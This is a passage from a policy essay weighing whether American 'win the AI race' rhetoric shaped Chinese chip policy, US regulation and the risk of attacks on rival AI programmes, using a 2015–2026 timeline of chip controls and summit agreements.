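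In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". The agreements fit this description because they reduce the danger of a misunderstanding without requiring either country to slow down.

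### No known attack

No government is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme to stop it from winning. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, players who were about to lose launched such attacks. Real governments face far greater risks, including nuclear war.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence about what leaders believe, because nobody has yet come visibly close enough to winning to provoke one. The period is also short. Even if the chance of an attack had been 20 percent a year from 2018 to 2026, there would have been about a 13 percent chance of no attack in those nine years.

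Any sabotage could also have remained secret. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread for some time before outside researchers identified it in 2010. A laboratory might never find out why a training run failed.

### Which side moved first

The self-fulfilling argument requires American words or actions to come before the Chinese changes they are supposed to have caused.

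| Date | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Industrial plan calls for more Chinese-made chips |
| July 2017 | | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| 2018–2019 | Tariffs on Chinese goods; trade restrictions on Huawei | |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips | |
| October 2023 | | Xi's initiative opposes technological monopolies |
| April 2025 | New limits on Nvidia's sales to China | Xi tells the Politburo to rely on Chinese technology |
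| July 2025 | H20 sales resume; Lutnick speaks of addiction | Regulators then discourage purchases of the H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump permits the H200 | Few orders follow |
| September 2026 | Trump says "whoever wins AI wins" | Xi agrees to an incident channel less than two weeks later |
| November 2026 | New rule on remote access to chips | Xi agrees to human involvement in military decisions days later |

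China already wanted to lead in AI before the American controls, and its policy of making its own chips was several years old by then. The controls probably made self-reliance more urgent, since Chinese companies could no longer count on buying what they needed.

Lutnick's interview of July 15, 2025 is the best example of American words affecting Chinese conduct. He said that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and then made his remark about addiction. According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which cites the Financial Times, senior Chinese leaders found this "insulting". Three Chinese agencies then stepped up their efforts to steer companies towards domestic chips. Talk of addiction is especially offensive in China, which fought two wars with Britain over opium in the nineteenth century.

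Tom's Hardware cautions that China had been trying for several years to move away from foreign chips. Lutnick had also given Chinese officials a practical reason to worry by telling them that the sales were meant to make their country dependent. They might have reacted the same way to a leaked memo with the same content in politer language.

China's reaction also differed from what the self-fulfilling argument predicts, since its regulators turned away computing power that would have helped in a sprint to superintelligence. In November 2026 Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

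American rhetoric about dominance could weaken supporters of AI safety guardrails in China, though the evidence here is only one person's remark, reported second-hand. The China specialist Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who wanted guardrails.

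### Other causes of the same conduct

Many of these events would probably have happened without any winner-take-all claims, because states normally keep useful military technology from their rivals. During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, and no one had to believe that computers would decide everything.

Trade explains some of the reversals on chips. According to Arbiterz's *China Restricts Sales of Nvidia H20 AI Chips*, the United States let H20 sales resume after a framework trade deal under which China resumed some of its own exports. On this account, the United States used the chips to bargain. Nvidia also wanted its customers back, and the 25 percent fee on the H200 gave the government a share of the proceeds.

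Taiwan would divide the United States and China even if AI did not exist, since Beijing claims the island and Washington arms it. AI has made the dispute more dangerous because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. So far, China's more visible leverage has come from trade.

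Technical progress is the best explanation for the new oversight, because officials faced a specific danger. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials negotiated the first draft of the order in May, and by late June the administration was deciding who could use new models. Bessent, who handled much of the response to Mythos, later led the talks with China about incidents.

The timing also counts against rhetoric as the main cause. Trump spoke of winning the race in July 2025, May 2026 and September 2026. Over the same period he loosened the chip controls twice and then tightened them, and his administration went from opposing almost all federal checks on AI to approving individual releases. Because the rhetoric hardly changed, it can't explain why policy moved in both directions. It may still have ruled out some policies, such as the international regulation that Kratsios rejects.

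### Regulation, speed and crises

The evidence is strongest for an effect on domestic regulation, where talk of the race seems to have delayed and weakened American rules without preventing them. In May 2026 the argument and the telephone call are known, a reason was given publicly, and the text changed measurably. The race argument also failed at times, as with the ban on state laws, and the events of June show that fear of a new model could outweigh it within weeks.

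The evidence that the rhetoric changed the pace of the race is weaker and points in more than one direction. The belief that the winner would gain a decisive advantage probably helped sustain the chip controls, which were meant to slow China but may have hastened the development of its chip industry. American companies spent enormous sums on data centres, but they also expected large profits, and no one knows how much they would have spent without the rhetoric about China.

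There is almost no direct evidence of how governments would act in a crisis over an AI programme, because there has been no public one. The models and games suggest that exaggerating the stakes would make an attack more likely. The agreements of September and November 2026 suggest that leaders who talk about winning can still take precautions, at least while neither thinks the other is about to win.
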